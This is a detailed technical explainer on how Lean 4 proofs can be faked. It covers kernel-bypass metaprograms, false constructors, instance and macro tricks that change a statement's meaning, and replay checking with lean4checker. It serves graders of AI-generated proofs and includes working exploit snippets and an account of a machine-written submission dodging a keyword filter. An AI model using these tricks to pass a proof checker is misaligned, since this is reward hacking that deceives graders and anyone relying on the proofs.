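Kyle Miller observed that the function Wieser used assumes its inputs are already well formed, so he wrote a version that checks this first. He could still defeat it with declarations that refer to one another in a circle. In the simplest case, a theorem `super_false : False` has its own name as its body. The table lists `super_false` as having the type `False`, so the body has the type that the statement requires, and each part is well formed if the checker can look the theorem up while checking it. A checker detects the circularity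 only if it starts from an environment that doesn't yet contain the theorem. Scott Morrison's prototype of a replay tool did this, and it rejected `super_false` as an unknown constant.

Adam Topaz described a different edit, in which a metaprogram deletes a structure and puts a bad one in its place under the same name. Terms that mention the structure look the same, but their meaning has changed. For example, Lean represents each element of the type `Fin 3` as a natural number together with a proof that the number is below 3. If a metaprogram replaced `Fin` with a structure that has the number but not the proof, someone could construct an element of `Fin 3` from the number 7. An older theorem still in the table states that every element of `Fin 3` is below 3, so applying it to this new element gives 7 < 3. The older theorem's proof is correct, but the kernel checked it against the original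 definition of `Fin`, which the metaprogram deleted.

A metaprogram can also remove declarations. Arthur Adjedj noted that deleting a few core constants would leave most of the other declarations ill-formed, because their statements and proofs would refer to names that no longer exist.

Henrik Böving asked about constructors, the basic ways of building an element of a type. `False` has no proofs because it has no constructors, but Carneiro wrote an entry that lists one anyway. A constructor has a type but no body, so a checker that compares bodies with types has nothing to compare. Normally, the kernel works out the entries for constructors and recursors (the rules for reasoning by cases and induction) from an author's definition of an inductive type, so a checker has to generate them again and compare them with the ones in the table. Carneiro warned that the stored description of an inductive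 type has many other fields that the kernel assumes to be consistent, and that an attacker could also falsify the types of Lean's built-in quotient operations.

Wieser's command checks whether a single declaration is well formed. These edits get past this check by changing the environment around the declaration, so a checker has to rebuild that environment in order instead of starting from the finished table.

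### How the interface has changed

Limperg's code depends on a layout of the environment that Lean's developers have since changed. In 2023 the table of constants was a field of the environment that metaprograms handled, so `{ env with constants }` could swap in an edited copy. According to Lean's API documentation, metaprograms now handle a wrapper around the kernel's own environment. The wrapper lets Lean elaborate several declarations in parallel, while the environment inside it still receives them one at a time. In December 2024 the developers also deprecated an older function for adding declarations, because its replacement registers new namespaces. An author can still add a declaration without a kernel check after these changes.

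The current way to store a theorem without a kernel check is arguably simpler than Limperg's. The ordinary function for adding declarations relies on a lower-level one, `addDeclCore`, whose `doCheck` argument defaults to `true`. A caller can pass `false` to store the declaration unchecked, without editing the table by hand. The documentation describes `addDeclCore` as plumbing and directs most users to the ordinary function, but a metaprogram can call either.

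*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service for checking and editing Lean proofs. The paper presents an attack from lean4checker's own test suite as the standard test case. The attack calls `addDeclCore` with checking turned off to install a declaration named `false` whose type is `False`. lean4checker rejects the result, but the service's proof checker, `verify_proof`, accepts it because, for speed, it assumes that every declaration was added in the ordinary way.

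Xin and colleagues had not observed this attack in production traffic, but their own checker can't detect it. The best evidence therefore comes from 1,000 production requests that they also ran through Comparator, a stricter tool that repeats the kernel's check. Comparator ran out of time on 62 of them. Among the rest, `verify_proof` and Comparator accepted the same 58 proofs. This sample is small enough that, if one accepted proof in twenty relied on an unchecked declaration, it would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.95^58). The requests also came from clients who wanted correct proofs, so the result is weak evidence about a model whose training rewards anything that passes.

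### Whether Lean should close the interface

Adjedj proposed that users should add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. Lean doesn't let users make the kernel accept an ill-typed term, and he argued that it shouldn't let them build an ill-typed environment either, because the kernel checks every term in the context of that environment.

Topaz disagreed, because he liked that Lean 4 gives users control over everything. His one exception was that a user should not be able to add a proof of `False`. Adjedj replied that his proposal was the way to achieve that. Adjedj had the stronger argument, because Lean can't forbid proofs of `False` while letting users add other entries to the table unchecked. An unchecked entry can state anything, including something from which `False` follows only after a long argument, so Lean would have to check every entry to exclude the bad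 ones.

As a compromise, Van Doorn suggested letting users keep editing the environment but having the kernel check new entries when the environment changes, when a proof first uses them, or when Lean writes the .olean file. He hoped this wouldn't slow Lean down much. Topaz suggested a command that would verify every declaration on request, so that Buzzard could run it at the end of his proof, and Morrison later proposed something similar. Carneiro replied that such a command works only if the file hasn't overridden it, and that overriding it is as easy as overriding `def` or `#print axioms`.

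This is why Carneiro and Sebastian Ullrich wanted the check to happen in another process. Carneiro had known about the exploit for some time but had not drawn much attention to it, because he considered it inherent in Lean 4's architecture. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced a separate checker for .olean files on the day of Limperg's post, and lean4checker appeared three days later. Lean's developers have kept to this position. In the August 2026 release notes, they distinguish kernel bugs that survive export to an outside checker from bugs that only a malicious metaprogram in the same process can exploit, and they describe running such a metaprogram as "already known to be unsafe".

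Much of the disagreement in Limperg's thread was about whether code could skip the kernel check by accident. Wieser worried about well-meaning code, such as a faulty program that generates routine definitions for a new type and adds them without a check. Carneiro thought this was basically impossible, because the author would have to use a low-level interface that nobody uses in practice. Chris Wong drew a comparison with Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. A Rust program can overwrite its own memory by writing to a special system file, but Rust's developers don't count this as a hole in the language. Srinivas replied that an exploit in one library becomes an accident for everyone who builds on it. Carneiro proposed treating such a library like malware and removing it. Srinivas objected that nobody can inspect hundreds of indirect dependencies, and Carneiro agreed that this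 was a job for a checker.

By the end they agreed about the remedy but still disagreed about what users may expect from Lean. Peiran Wu, who was about to start a study group, had heard that a Lean proof is correct if it compiles. He decided to tell the group that this holds for their own code but not for code they find on GitHub.

The participants mostly had careless authors or determined attackers in mind. A model in training differs from both because it finds exploits by trial and error. A determined attacker could still tamper with the kernel if the interface were closed, but closing it should work better against a model. A model is much more likely to produce one line with `debug.skipKernelTC`, or a call with `doCheck` set to `false`, than a working attack on the memory of a running process. Removing the easy methods would leave fewer exploits for training to reinforce, though a grader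 would still need an outside check.

Closing the metaprogramming interface would still leave the option to skip kernel checks. Lean could record each skipped check as an axiom, just as it records a missing proof as `sorryAx`. RexWang could then still have timed the proof, and anyone who printed the theorem's axioms would have seen that the kernel had not checked it. Miller mentioned a more radical possibility, a mode that restricts a file to mathematics and withholds the metaprogramming interface. This is attractive for graders, since most competition problems don't require new metaprograms. Proofs in this mode could still use tactics from a trusted library.

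Lean 3 kept its environment closed, so the open design is a choice. In *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, a post on the forum of the proof assistant Rocq, Hu asked whether other systems also expose an interface that bypasses the type checker. The growing use of AI agents prompted the question. Hu was inclined to think that Rocq's design prevents the problem but admitted knowing little about its internals, so the post doesn't establish that Rocq is safer.

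### Signs in the source text

A reader with only the source file can search it for the names that these methods use:

| Text in the file | What it can do | Honest use |
|---|---|---|
| `debug.skipKernelTC` | Stores theorems without the kernel's check | Finding out why a proof is slow |
| `modifyEnv`, `setEnv` | Replaces the environment | Recording information for tactics, such as lemmas for `simp` |
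| `addDeclCore`, `doCheck` | Adds a declaration with checking off | Implementing Lean's ordinary adding function |
| `addDeclWithoutChecking` | Adds a declaration without a check | Getting around a slow kernel check for a time |
| `elab`, `macro`, `run_cmd` | Runs the author's code or changes what a command means | New notation, commands and tactics |

Some of these names are stronger grounds for suspicion than others. `elab` and `macro` are common in good Lean code, so they justify only a closer look. `modifyEnv` is less common but has ordinary uses, because the environment also stores data that tactics such as `simp` rely on. A submitted proof does not need `debug.skipKernelTC` or `doCheck` set to `false`, so a judge can reject a file that contains either, or remove the setting and see whether the proof still passes.

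The absence of these names from a proof file is weak evidence that the kernel checked its theorems. The option may be set in the project's build configuration or on the command line, which a search of the proof file will miss. The metaprogram may be in an imported file, so that the submission contains only a harmless-looking command like `add_false`. Limperg's example begins with `import Lean`, but a file that imports Mathlib doesn't need that line, because Mathlib already imports Lean's metaprogramming library.

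An author can also evade a filter that searches for specific words. Xin and colleagues mention a machine-generated submission that assembled the keyword `axiom` from two pieces of text, so the word never appeared in the file. Rute made a related point about filters that ban a tactic by name. A filter that searches for `native_decide` would miss one exploit associated with that tactic, which calls the underlying function, `Lean.reduceBool`, instead.

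Length is another obstacle. Buzzard imagined a million lines of code presented as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader can examine the short statement, but finding one bad entry in the table would mean reading everything else. He thought a program should do that. The program can inspect the .olean file instead of guessing what the source text will do, because any theorem that another file can import must be in the .olean file, along with whatever the author has supplied as its proof.

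## Replaying a compiled file through the kernel

lean4checker reads the declarations in a compiled .olean file and sends them through the kernel again. This is called replay. The tool runs none of the code that produced the declarations, so a metaprogram that bypassed the kernel during the build cannot do so again. Lean has included the tool since version 4.28.0, under the name leanchecker.

### The replay procedure

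The judge first runs an ordinary `lake build`. This runs the frontend, including any metaprograms in the project, and writes an .olean file for each module (a Lean file that other files can import). The checker then loads one of these .olean files, collects its declarations in a table indexed by name, and passes the table to the library function `replay`.

A theorem has to enter the environment after the lemmas it cites, but the table doesn't record the order in which Lean added its entries. `replay` therefore works out an order from the declarations themselves. According to Lean's API documentation, it keeps one set of names that are `remaining` and another of names that are `pending`, and it handles each name recursively. In outline:

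```text
replay(name):
    if name is not in remaining, return
    move name from remaining to pending
    replay every constant that its type or body mentions
    if name is a constructor or recursor, postpone it
    otherwise rebuild the declaration and send it to the kernel
    if the kernel rejects the declaration, stop with an error
```

For example, the statement of `four` mentions `instAddNat`. If both are in the table, `replay` finds `instAddNat` while processing `four`, sends it to the kernel first, and then returns to `four`. If a name is not in `remaining`, it has already been started or comes from an import, so `replay` skips it.

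The kernel generates constructors and recursors itself, so `replay` waits until it has sent all the inductive types, then compares each constructor and recursor from the file with the kernel's own and reports an error if any differ. A file that lists a constructor for `False` fails this check because the kernel generates none.

`replay` skips definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial`, which exist for running programs. An `unsafe` definition may break the rules of Lean's logic, and a `partial` function may never finish. Skipping them does not let a false theorem through, because the kernel rejects any ordinary theorem that relies on either. But a successful replay does not show that such programs behave correctly.

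The `replay` function has uses beyond checking. Morrison (2024), in *Lean.Replay*, explained that it belongs in Lean itself because the REPL also calls it. Jannis Limperg added that Aesop, a proof-search tactic, uses it to merge the environments from different branches of its search. Limperg thought it safer to send the entries through the kernel than to copy them across directly, as `add_false` does. Since July 2026, Lean's documentation has directed programmers to a version of `replay` that works on the kernel's own environment instead of the frontend's wrapper around it.

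### False theorems in replay

When Lean builds the file from Limperg's thread, it runs `add_false`, and the resulting .olean file contains an entry called `falso` whose statement and body are both `False`. The .olean file does not contain the `example` on the last line, which uses `falso`, because Lean does not store examples.

The checker loads the entry without running `add_false`. The statement and body of `falso` mention only `False`, which comes from an import, so `replay` can send the theorem to the kernel straight away. The kernel works out the type of the body, which is `Prop`, and compares it with the statement. Morrison tried this with a prototype of the tool, and the kernel answered:

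```text
declaration type mismatch, 'falso' has type
  Prop
but it is expected to have type
  False
```

Lean would have given the same answer during the build if the metaprogram had submitted the theorem to the kernel.

The circular theorem `super_false`, whose body is its own name, fails at a different point. `replay` moves `super_false` from `remaining` to `pending` and searches its body for other constants. It finds only `super_false`, which is no longer in `remaining`, so the recursion stops and `replay` sends the theorem to the kernel. The kernel reports an "unknown constant" because its environment does not contain `super_false` yet. Longer circles fail in the same way. If `a` refers to `b` and `b` refers to `a`, `replay` starts with `a`, moves on to `b`, finds `a` already pending, and sends `b` to the kernel before adding `a` to the environment.

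Replay also catches theorems such as `hiThere` that entered the environment with `debug.skipKernelTC`, because `replay` calls the kernel regardless of which options the author set or where. It also catches a true lemma stored without a proof, because the kernel accepts an entry's body only if that body proves the statement.

### Three days in September 2023

Limperg posted his example on 23 September 2023. Less than two hours later, Sebastian Ullrich replied that it should be easy to write a small Lean program that loads a module and all its imports, then resends every declaration to the kernel. Leonardo de Moura then set out a plan for the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. The FRO would first release a checker for .olean files, then extend it to read a text format for exported proofs, and in the longer term help Chris Bailey adapt his Rust checker to Lean 4.

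Morrison had a working prototype 17 hours after Limperg's post and released lean4checker on 26 September, with a large speed improvement by Mario Carneiro. The tool was about 260 lines on top of the kernel, and Morrison invited people to attack it.

Henrik Böving found a weakness within six hours. The tool's first version ignored constructors and recursors, and he asked whether someone could insert false ones. Morrison saw that a false constructor could get through if it was added in one file and used in another. If a metaprogram in `A.lean` added a false constructor for `False`, the tool dropped it when replaying `A`, so any theorem in `A` that used it failed. But if only `B.lean` used the constructor, `A` passed. The tool then replayed `B` on top of the environment stored for `A`, which still contained the constructor, so `B` passed too.

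Morrison fixed this in under two hours by adding the comparison with the kernel's own constructors and recursors. The same update introduced the `--fresh` option, which starts from an empty environment and replays the imports as well. Morrison warned that running it on Mathlib would take a while.

Carneiro thought the weakness came from the .olean format. The file records the finished table, but the kernel needs the sequence of declarations that produced it, and some information is lost. Lean 3's export format recorded the sequence, and Carneiro would have preferred Lean 4 to do the same so that a checker would not have to reconstruct it.

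### One module or everything

The current tool comes with Lean and needs no installation. After a build, Lean's notice on Reservoir, the package registry, gives three ways to run it:

```bash
lake build                                    # compile the project
lake env leanchecker                          # replay the project's own files
lake env leanchecker Mathlib.Data.Nat.Basic   # replay a single module
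lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib          # replay a module and all its imports
```

Without `--fresh`, the checker starts with the environment from a module's imports and replays only what the module adds. Suppose a submission's `Helper.lean` contains `falso`, and its `Main.lean` imports that file and uses `falso` to prove the required theorem. Replaying `Main` alone succeeds because `falso` is already in the starting environment. Replaying both files, or replaying `Main` with `--fresh`, detects `falso`.

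The judge can get the same assurance without `--fresh` by replaying every module. Modules that import nothing start from an empty environment, so once they pass, the kernel has accepted everything in them. Modules that import only these start from an environment the kernel has accepted, and so on up to the final theorem. This reasoning fails for the first version of lean4checker, which could drop an entry without rejecting the file.

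A judge rarely needs to replay Mathlib for each submission. Replaying it once with `--fresh` is enough if the submission can't alter the compiled library afterwards. The build runs the submission's code, which can write to files, so the judge should keep Mathlib's .olean files read-only or restore a clean copy before replay. The Lean Language Reference recommends `--fresh` on the module that contains the theorem, and describes omitting it as a way to save time when the other modules are trusted.

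According to its original instructions, lean4checker run without an argument replays every .olean file it can find, including those of Lean and all the project's dependencies. Srinivas complained in *RFC* (October 2024) that a project's automated check was spending most of its time on Mathlib. Morrison replied three days later that a new version checked only the current project by default. The same command may therefore check different files depending on the version of lean4checker.

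A judge can also waste time with `--fresh`. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a book with a companion library in Lean, reports that all 141 of the library's modules and its umbrella module passed a fresh replay on a computing cluster. An umbrella module normally imports the rest of its library, so a fresh replay of that one module would have covered the other 141. The book adds that the replay was run on a slightly earlier version than the released one and left out three libraries used only for a separate check of the theorem statements. Such a report should include both details, because a replay is evidence only about the files the checker read.

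### How long replay takes

Replay is much faster than a build because it skips parsing, elaboration and the search for proofs. In *CI Lean Environment Check* (Srinivas, 2024), Carneiro said lean4checker's running time was usually negligible and put it at 5–10% of build time for Mathlib. The first release added about six minutes to each run when Morrison proposed using it on every change to Mathlib. Both figures are for the ordinary mode, which can check many modules in parallel. `--fresh` uses a single thread because it puts every declaration into one growing environment.

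The closest published measurement of a complete replay comes from the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares Lean proof checkers. In late 2026, its *Test "mathlib"* reported that Lean's own kernel took 33.7 minutes and 9.9 GB of memory to check all of Mathlib. These figures are only a guide to the time and memory `--fresh` needs, because the Arena's checkers read Mathlib from a 5.9 GB text file, while leanchecker reads .olean files, which need almost no conversion. The Arena also calculates its times from the number of processor instructions, at six billion per second, to make results from different machines comparable, so the actual running time will differ.

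The same kernel's times for other tests show what the cost depends on:

| Test | Size of exported text | Time | Time per MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init, Lean's core library | 332 MB | 67 s | 0.20 s |
| Std, the standard library | 557 MB | 1.9 min | 0.20 s |
| Cedar, a model of an access-control language | 863 MB | 2.5 min | 0.17 s |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB | 9.4 min | 0.25 s |
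| `navier-stokes-euler` | 1.5 GB | 11.2 min | 0.45 s |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 0.34 s |
| `reachability` | 18 MB | 23.5 s | 1.30 s |

Size accounts for much of the difference in replay time between the large libraries, but the amount of calculation the kernel has to do also matters. `reachability` is about a twentieth of the size of Init and takes a third as long. One of the Arena's performance tests, a file of only 1.2 MB, takes 35.5 seconds, more than half the time for Init. Proofs by `decide` can also be small but slow to replay. Replaying RexWang's theorem about squares on the same version of Lean would take the kernel about 84 seconds, as it did during the build.

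A grader needs a time limit for replay as well as for the build, and should count a replay that runs out of time as a failure. Otherwise an author could avoid the check by storing a theorem with a proof that is extremely slow to check. Some correct proofs will fail under this rule.

For most submissions, replay time depends more on the mode than on the proof. At the Arena's rate, a fresh replay for each of 1,000 submissions that import all of Mathlib would take 562 hours of processor time, almost all of it spent on Mathlib. Replaying Mathlib once beforehand leaves only the imports to load and each submission's own declarations to check.

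Checking time also depends on the checker. The fastest program in the Arena, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in 63 seconds, 32 times faster than Lean's kernel. Carneiro's Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean, was between 20% and 50% slower than Lean's kernel when he published it. Both are separate kernels, so running one is a different test from replay with leanchecker, but nano-lean's time shows that checking all of Mathlib need not take half an hour.

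Memory can be a tighter limit than time in the parallel mode. Shreyas Srinivas ran Lean4Lean, which has the same interface as lean4checker, over the Equational Theories project and all its dependencies. The run filled 28 of his machine's 32 GB of memory, grew to 35 GB by using the disk, and crashed the system. Carneiro explained that the parallel threads build several copies of Mathlib in memory, and recalled that lean4checker does the same. Setting the environment variable `LEAN_NUM_THREADS` to a low number reduces memory use. With two threads, Srinivas's run used up to 10 GB.

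### Replay in routine use

Srinivas was testing these tools because he expected AI-generated proofs. The Equational Theories project, which Terence Tao started, set out to settle millions of implications between algebraic laws. Some contributions contained 70,000 to 80,000 lines of automatically generated Lean. Srinivas had not insisted on replay while the proofs came from conventional automatic provers such as Vampire, because those programs produced certificates that contributors used to rebuild the proofs in Lean. But he thought a modern AI system might discover the metaprogramming tricks. Tao replied that the additional check was worthwhile as long as it took minutes rather than hours.

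They also disagreed about how often to run it. Srinivas cited Mathlib's daily run as a possible model. Carneiro thought running it only daily was a poor decision even for Mathlib, because people who want high assurance should begin by running the program that provides it. His argument is stronger for a grader than for a library. If a bad theorem gets into Mathlib, the nightly run will find it and someone can remove it the next day, but a training process that runs replay once a day will already have rewarded the model for every exploit since the last run.

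The Language Reference recommends replay as part of a project's automated checks, and projects hosted on GitHub can turn it on by adding `lean4checker: true` to the configuration of the standard Lean action. For lean4checker's first two years, users had to get it separately and compile it with the same version of Lean as their project. Foreseeing this inconvenience, Arthur Paulino had proposed in Limperg's thread that the check be a setting in Lean's build tool, but Morrison preferred a separate repository. The developers merged lean4checker into Lean in version 4.28.0, released on 17 February 2026.

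The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) announces the change under the misleading heading "External Checker". The tool's instructions state that it is not an external verifier, because it uses Lean's kernel, and Carneiro gave Srinivas the same warning. leanchecker runs the kernel in a separate process, away from the metaprograms, but a kernel bug would affect both the build and the replay.

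### What a pass leaves open

When a module passes with `--fresh`, the kernel has accepted every theorem in it and in its imports, each based on declarations it had already accepted. Without `--fresh`, this holds for the module's own theorems, provided the imports are sound.

The Language Reference adds that replay can catch accidental faults in how Lean manages the kernel's state, for example when it processes proofs in parallel or loads imports. Such faults are plausible because the frontend lets its environment branch to work on several declarations at once, as Lean's documentation describes, and then has to bring the results into the kernel's single sequence. Version 4.19.0 once recorded a theorem in the frontend's table but not in the kernel's, although an ordinary error message exposed that bug. Neither the Reference nor the discussions in which the developers designed and tested the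 tool give an example of replay catching an accidental fault in a real library.

The best-documented alarm on a real project was false. Srinivas saw Lean4Lean report a problem in a module of ProofWidgets, one of Mathlib's dependencies. The cause was an .olean file from an older version of Lean, left behind after its source file was deleted. Nothing imported it, but the checker was reading every compiled file in the folder. A grader that rejects a submission for any error should therefore specify which modules to check.

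A theorem that depends on `sorryAx` or on an axiom the author invented still passes replay. Böving suggested adding a list of permitted axioms to lean4checker. Until a checker does this, the judge has to combine replay with a separate check of the axioms each proof uses. Replay ensures that every entry marked as a theorem has a proof, and the axiom check shows what those proofs assume. A program that reads the .olean file after the build should do the axiom check, because a submitted file can redefine `#print axioms`.

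Proofs by native evaluation, such as those from `native_decide`, can't be checked this way because leanchecker has no access to the compiler and can't repeat the calculation. The Reference advises avoiding native evaluation wherever a proof needs this level of checking.

Replay also doesn't check whether the file proves what the author was supposed to prove. DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs passed because Lean had stored no theorem for the kernel to reject, and a theorem about a redefined addition passes because its proof is correct. The checker assumes that the .olean file has a valid structure, which a hostile author can exploit.

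Finally, the result is only as reliable as the machine that produces it. Anne Baanen pointed out in Limperg's thread that Lean code could overwrite lean4checker with a program that prints "Looks good to me". Morrison found this a little silly, since a C program could replace a C compiler in the same way. That is a fair answer when a mathematician is checking a colleague's work, but a grader may build thousands of unreviewed files, and protecting the checker takes little effort. Wieser suggested storing the checker where the build can't write to it, and Böving suggested copying the .olean files to a virtual machine and replaying them there.

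A faulty setup can also look like a successful check. When Srinivas ran Lean4Lean on his project's root module, it finished immediately and printed nothing. Days later he was still asking Carneiro whether his script was working correctly, and the discussion ended without an answer. Anyone who automates replay can test their setup by adding Limperg's `falso` to one of the project's modules and confirming that the checker rejects it.

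## Statements whose notation or instances were changed

Replay shows that the kernel accepts a theorem's proof, but not which proposition the theorem states. In May 2025, about a week after Lean users found the faulty DeepSeek proofs, Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, posted two lines that pass every check from the build to replay:

```lean
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
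```

The first line registers an instance that makes `+` on the natural numbers mean multiplication, and `local` keeps it from affecting other files. When several instances fit, Lean tries the newest first, so it uses this one instead of the built-in one. The theorem therefore states that 1 times 0 is 0. The tactic `rfl` proves an equation when both sides compute to the same value, so the proof is correct.

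### The term behind the text

Once the elaborator has filled in the missing arguments, the two versions of the statement look like this:

```lean
-- the reader sees
1 + 0 = 0

-- the kernel receives
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 0 (instOfNatNat 0)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 0 (instOfNatNat 0))
```

With ordinary addition, the term would be the same except that it would use Lean's own `instAddNat` instead of Rute's `instNatAdd`. The kernel unfolds `HAdd.hAdd` through `instHAdd` to `instNatAdd`, which defines addition as `Nat.mul`, and evaluates `Nat.mul 1 0` to 0.

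The build succeeds because Lean allows several instances for the same symbol and type. The axiom list is empty because an instance is a definition, and `foo` needs no axiom. `#check foo` and `#print foo`, the commands that display a theorem, both show `1 + 0 = 0` because the delaborator turns `HAdd.hAdd` back into a plus sign and leaves out the instance. lean4checker replays `instNatAdd` and `foo` through the kernel, which correctly accepts both. According to the Lean Language Reference, a successful replay is therefore meaningful only if the authors have not used Lean's extensibility to change how it interprets the statement.

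Some tactics misbehave after such a change. In *Instance override phenomenon*, Jäckle (2025) made `+` mean subtraction. Lean then evaluated `2 + 3` to 0, since subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0. The tactic `dsimp` still simplified the sum to 5, and Lean raised a bizarre error. The tactic's built-in step for adding numerals assumes the standard instance, the same shortcut that produced the false theorem `hiThere`. Eric Wieser thought this was arguably a bug, while Bhavik Mehta considered it intended, because a comment in Lean's source warns that overriding these instances causes problems. Either way, this behavior is poor protection against a false instance, because `rfl` and the kernel use whichever instance the term contains.

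### Other ways to change a statement

An instance is only one of the things an author can change. The table shows whether a reader who looks at the theorem alone would discover each change:

| What the author changed | Source line | `#check` | Full term, printed by a trusted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instance | No | No | Yes, if the reader looks up the instance |
| A notation | No | Yes, unless the author also changed how Lean prints it | Yes |
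| What a name refers to | No | Only from outside the namespace | Yes, except for lookalike letters |
| The assumptions | No | Shows them, but not that they conflict | The same |
| The `theorem` command | No | Yes, if `#check` still works normally | Yes |

*Notation.* A macro can replace a symbol before Lean looks for an instance:

```lean
macro_rules
  | `($a + $b) => `($a * $b)

theorem bar : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
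#check bar        -- bar : 1 * 0 = 0
```

The finished term contains ordinary multiplication, so `#check` shows the change. But authors can also change how Lean displays terms, and a second rule that prints `*` as `+` would hide the macro again.

In *Cheating at proofs using multiple instances*, Lee (2025) proved in a few lines a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lee registered an instance in which every power equals 1, which reduced the statement to 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Lee observed that the trick fails if the statement uses explicit function names, as in `Nat.add (Nat.pow a n) (Nat.pow b n) ≠ Nat.pow c n`, because nobody can give `Nat.pow` a second definition.

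An author can make the name `Nat.pow` refer to a function other than the standard one. Inside a namespace called `Contest`, the line `def Nat.pow (_ _ : Nat) : Nat := 1` defines a function with the full name `Contest.Nat.pow`. For the rest of the namespace, `Nat.pow` refers to this function. `#check` also prints its name as `Nat.pow` there, but prints the full name elsewhere.

Numerals are overloaded too. In Lee's thread, Matt Diamond redefined the numeral 0 as 1 and proved `(1 : Nat) = 0` by `rfl`. *Adversarial inputs*, a chapter of the handbook on the kernel, discusses Unicode lookalikes. An author could define a property whose name starts with a Greek capital epsilon and otherwise matches Mathlib's `Even`. The two names would look the same in most fonts, but a program that compares characters would immediately tell them apart.

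*Assumptions.* The `variable` command declares assumptions that Lean adds to later theorems:

```lean
variable (n : Nat) (h : n < n)
include h
theorem collapse : n = n + 1 := absurd h (Nat.lt_irrefl n)
```

The last line appears to claim that every number equals its successor. `#check collapse` also shows the assumption `h : n < n`, which no number satisfies. Other contradictions are less obvious. A theorem about a finite field of characteristic zero has three ordinary-looking assumptions, but no such field exists, so any conclusion can be proved from them. A judge can rule out a contradiction by constructing one example that meets all the assumptions.

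Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, named inconsistent variables as one of the simplest ways an AI-written proof might look believable when it isn't.

The meaning of a `variable` line can also change after it is written. Lean stores the text of the line and elaborates it again for each later theorem, using the notation and instances in force at that point. *Local notation leads to hidden sorry* (Voss, 2024) describes a related problem, found by accident, in which a `variable` line that used a local notation put a hidden `sorry` into the type of a definition. In that case the axiom list did reveal the problem, because it included `sorryAx`.

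*Commands.* A subtler version of the macro that makes `theorem` do nothing stores the trivial statement `True` under the required name. The theorem then exists, has a valid proof and passes replay. `#check` would show `True`, but the author can redefine `#check` just like `#print axioms`, so a judge who adds either command to the end of a submission may be running the author's version. Importing the submission into a new file does not solve this, since the macros can be imported too.

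A bug might also change a theorem's statement without anyone redefining anything. In the DeepSeek incident, an everyday tactic made a theorem disappear. Rute asked what would happen if the next bug instead turned the theorem into a different one. The source would contain an ordinary theorem and an ordinary proof, so a reader would find nothing suspicious in it.

### How much a reader has to inspect

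Kevin Buzzard and Wieser disagreed in Limperg's thread about how serious this problem is. Buzzard had never worried much about abuse of notation, because a reader can easily check a short statement such as Fermat's Last Theorem, however long the proof is. Wieser replied that the statement also depends on instances hidden elsewhere in the file, and that the trace of Lean's search for them is often thousands of lines long.

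Buzzard has the better case on Fermat's Last Theorem itself. The statement uses numerals, `<`, `^` and `+`, all on natural numbers, so a reader must look up four kinds of overloaded symbol. The difficulty is finding a check that the author can't get around. Ruben Van de Velde suggested proving facts about the definitions, such as that `2 ^ 2` is 4. But Yakov Pechersky had already pointed out that a false definition of `^` could be correct for exponent 2 and wrong for the others.

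Buzzard made a stronger suggestion, which was to prove the basic rules that define each operation. For powers, these are `a ^ 0 = 1` and `a ^ (n + 1) = a ^ n * a` for all `a` and `n`, which together determine every value if the other symbols have their usual meaning. Daniel Weber objected that an author could prove the rules and then redefine the power. Proving them again after the theorem would not rule this out, because an author can make an instance apply to a single theorem. The rules must be proved for the particular instance in the theorem's term, so the reader needs to see that term.

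Geoffrey Irving proposed avoiding Lean's notation by defining the natural numbers, addition and powers from first principles and stating the theorem with those. Wieser pointed out that Lean would treat the new numbers as a different type, so the two statements would not match automatically. Irving answered that a proof could connect them, and Martin Dvořák sketched one with three lemmas left unfinished. His final statement avoids overloaded arithmetic by applying two newly defined functions, `MyAdd` and `MyPow`, to numbers of a new type, `MyNat`. Each base has the form `a.suc`, where `suc` adds 1, so it is always positive, and the exponent `n.suc.suc.suc` is always at least 3. If the original theorem had used Lee's false power, one of the three lemmas would be false and the derivation would fail. But Irving noticed that the sketch began by importing the suspicious file, whose instances and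 macros could change the meaning of everything below.

Wieser's concern is more serious for a statement about algebraic structures. Suppose a theorem contains `x + y` for elements of an arbitrary field `K`. Mathlib builds fields up from simpler structures, and Lean has to work its way down to an addition. It can do so like this:

```lean
@instHAdd K
  (@Distrib.toAdd K
    (@NonUnitalNonAssocSemiring.toDistrib K
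      (@NonAssocSemiring.toNonUnitalNonAssocSemiring K
        (@Semiring.toNonAssocSemiring K
          (@DivisionSemiring.toSemiring K
            (@Semifield.toDivisionSemiring K
              (@Field.toSemifield K inst)))))))
```

One plus sign hides this chain. If `K` were a specific field, `inst` would stand for a further construction, and each product, power and numeral in the statement would have its own chain. The chain is still much shorter than the trace Wieser described, because the trace also records the routes Lean tried and abandoned.

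A rich structure is also harder to fake than a bare symbol. An `Add Nat` instance can use any function from two natural numbers to a natural number, but a `Field` instance must include proofs of the field laws. The instance can still define the wrong field. There are as many real numbers as complex numbers, so an author could use a one-to-one correspondence to copy the arithmetic of the real numbers onto the complex numbers. Using the operations from this instance, the author could then validly prove that no complex number squares to −1.

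The disagreement matters less if the judge trusts the library. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) argued that a reader who trusts the proof checker needs to read only the assumptions, the statement, and the definitions on which the statement directly or indirectly rests. A program can collect those definitions and remove the ones that come from an untouched copy of Mathlib, so that the judge reads only the definitions the submission added. This would leave `instNatAdd` for Rute's theorem and no definitions for a field theorem that uses only Mathlib's, however long its chains are.

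An empty list is not proof of an honest statement, though. A macro can turn `1 + 0` into

```lean
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat ⟨Nat.mul⟩ 1 0
```

which refers only to Lean's own definitions and, by default, still prints as `1 + 0`. The reader would have to notice `⟨Nat.mul⟩` in the full term. This is hard to do reliably in a long statement, and it is a good reason to let a program compare the term with a trusted statement.

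### Printing a statement and reading it back

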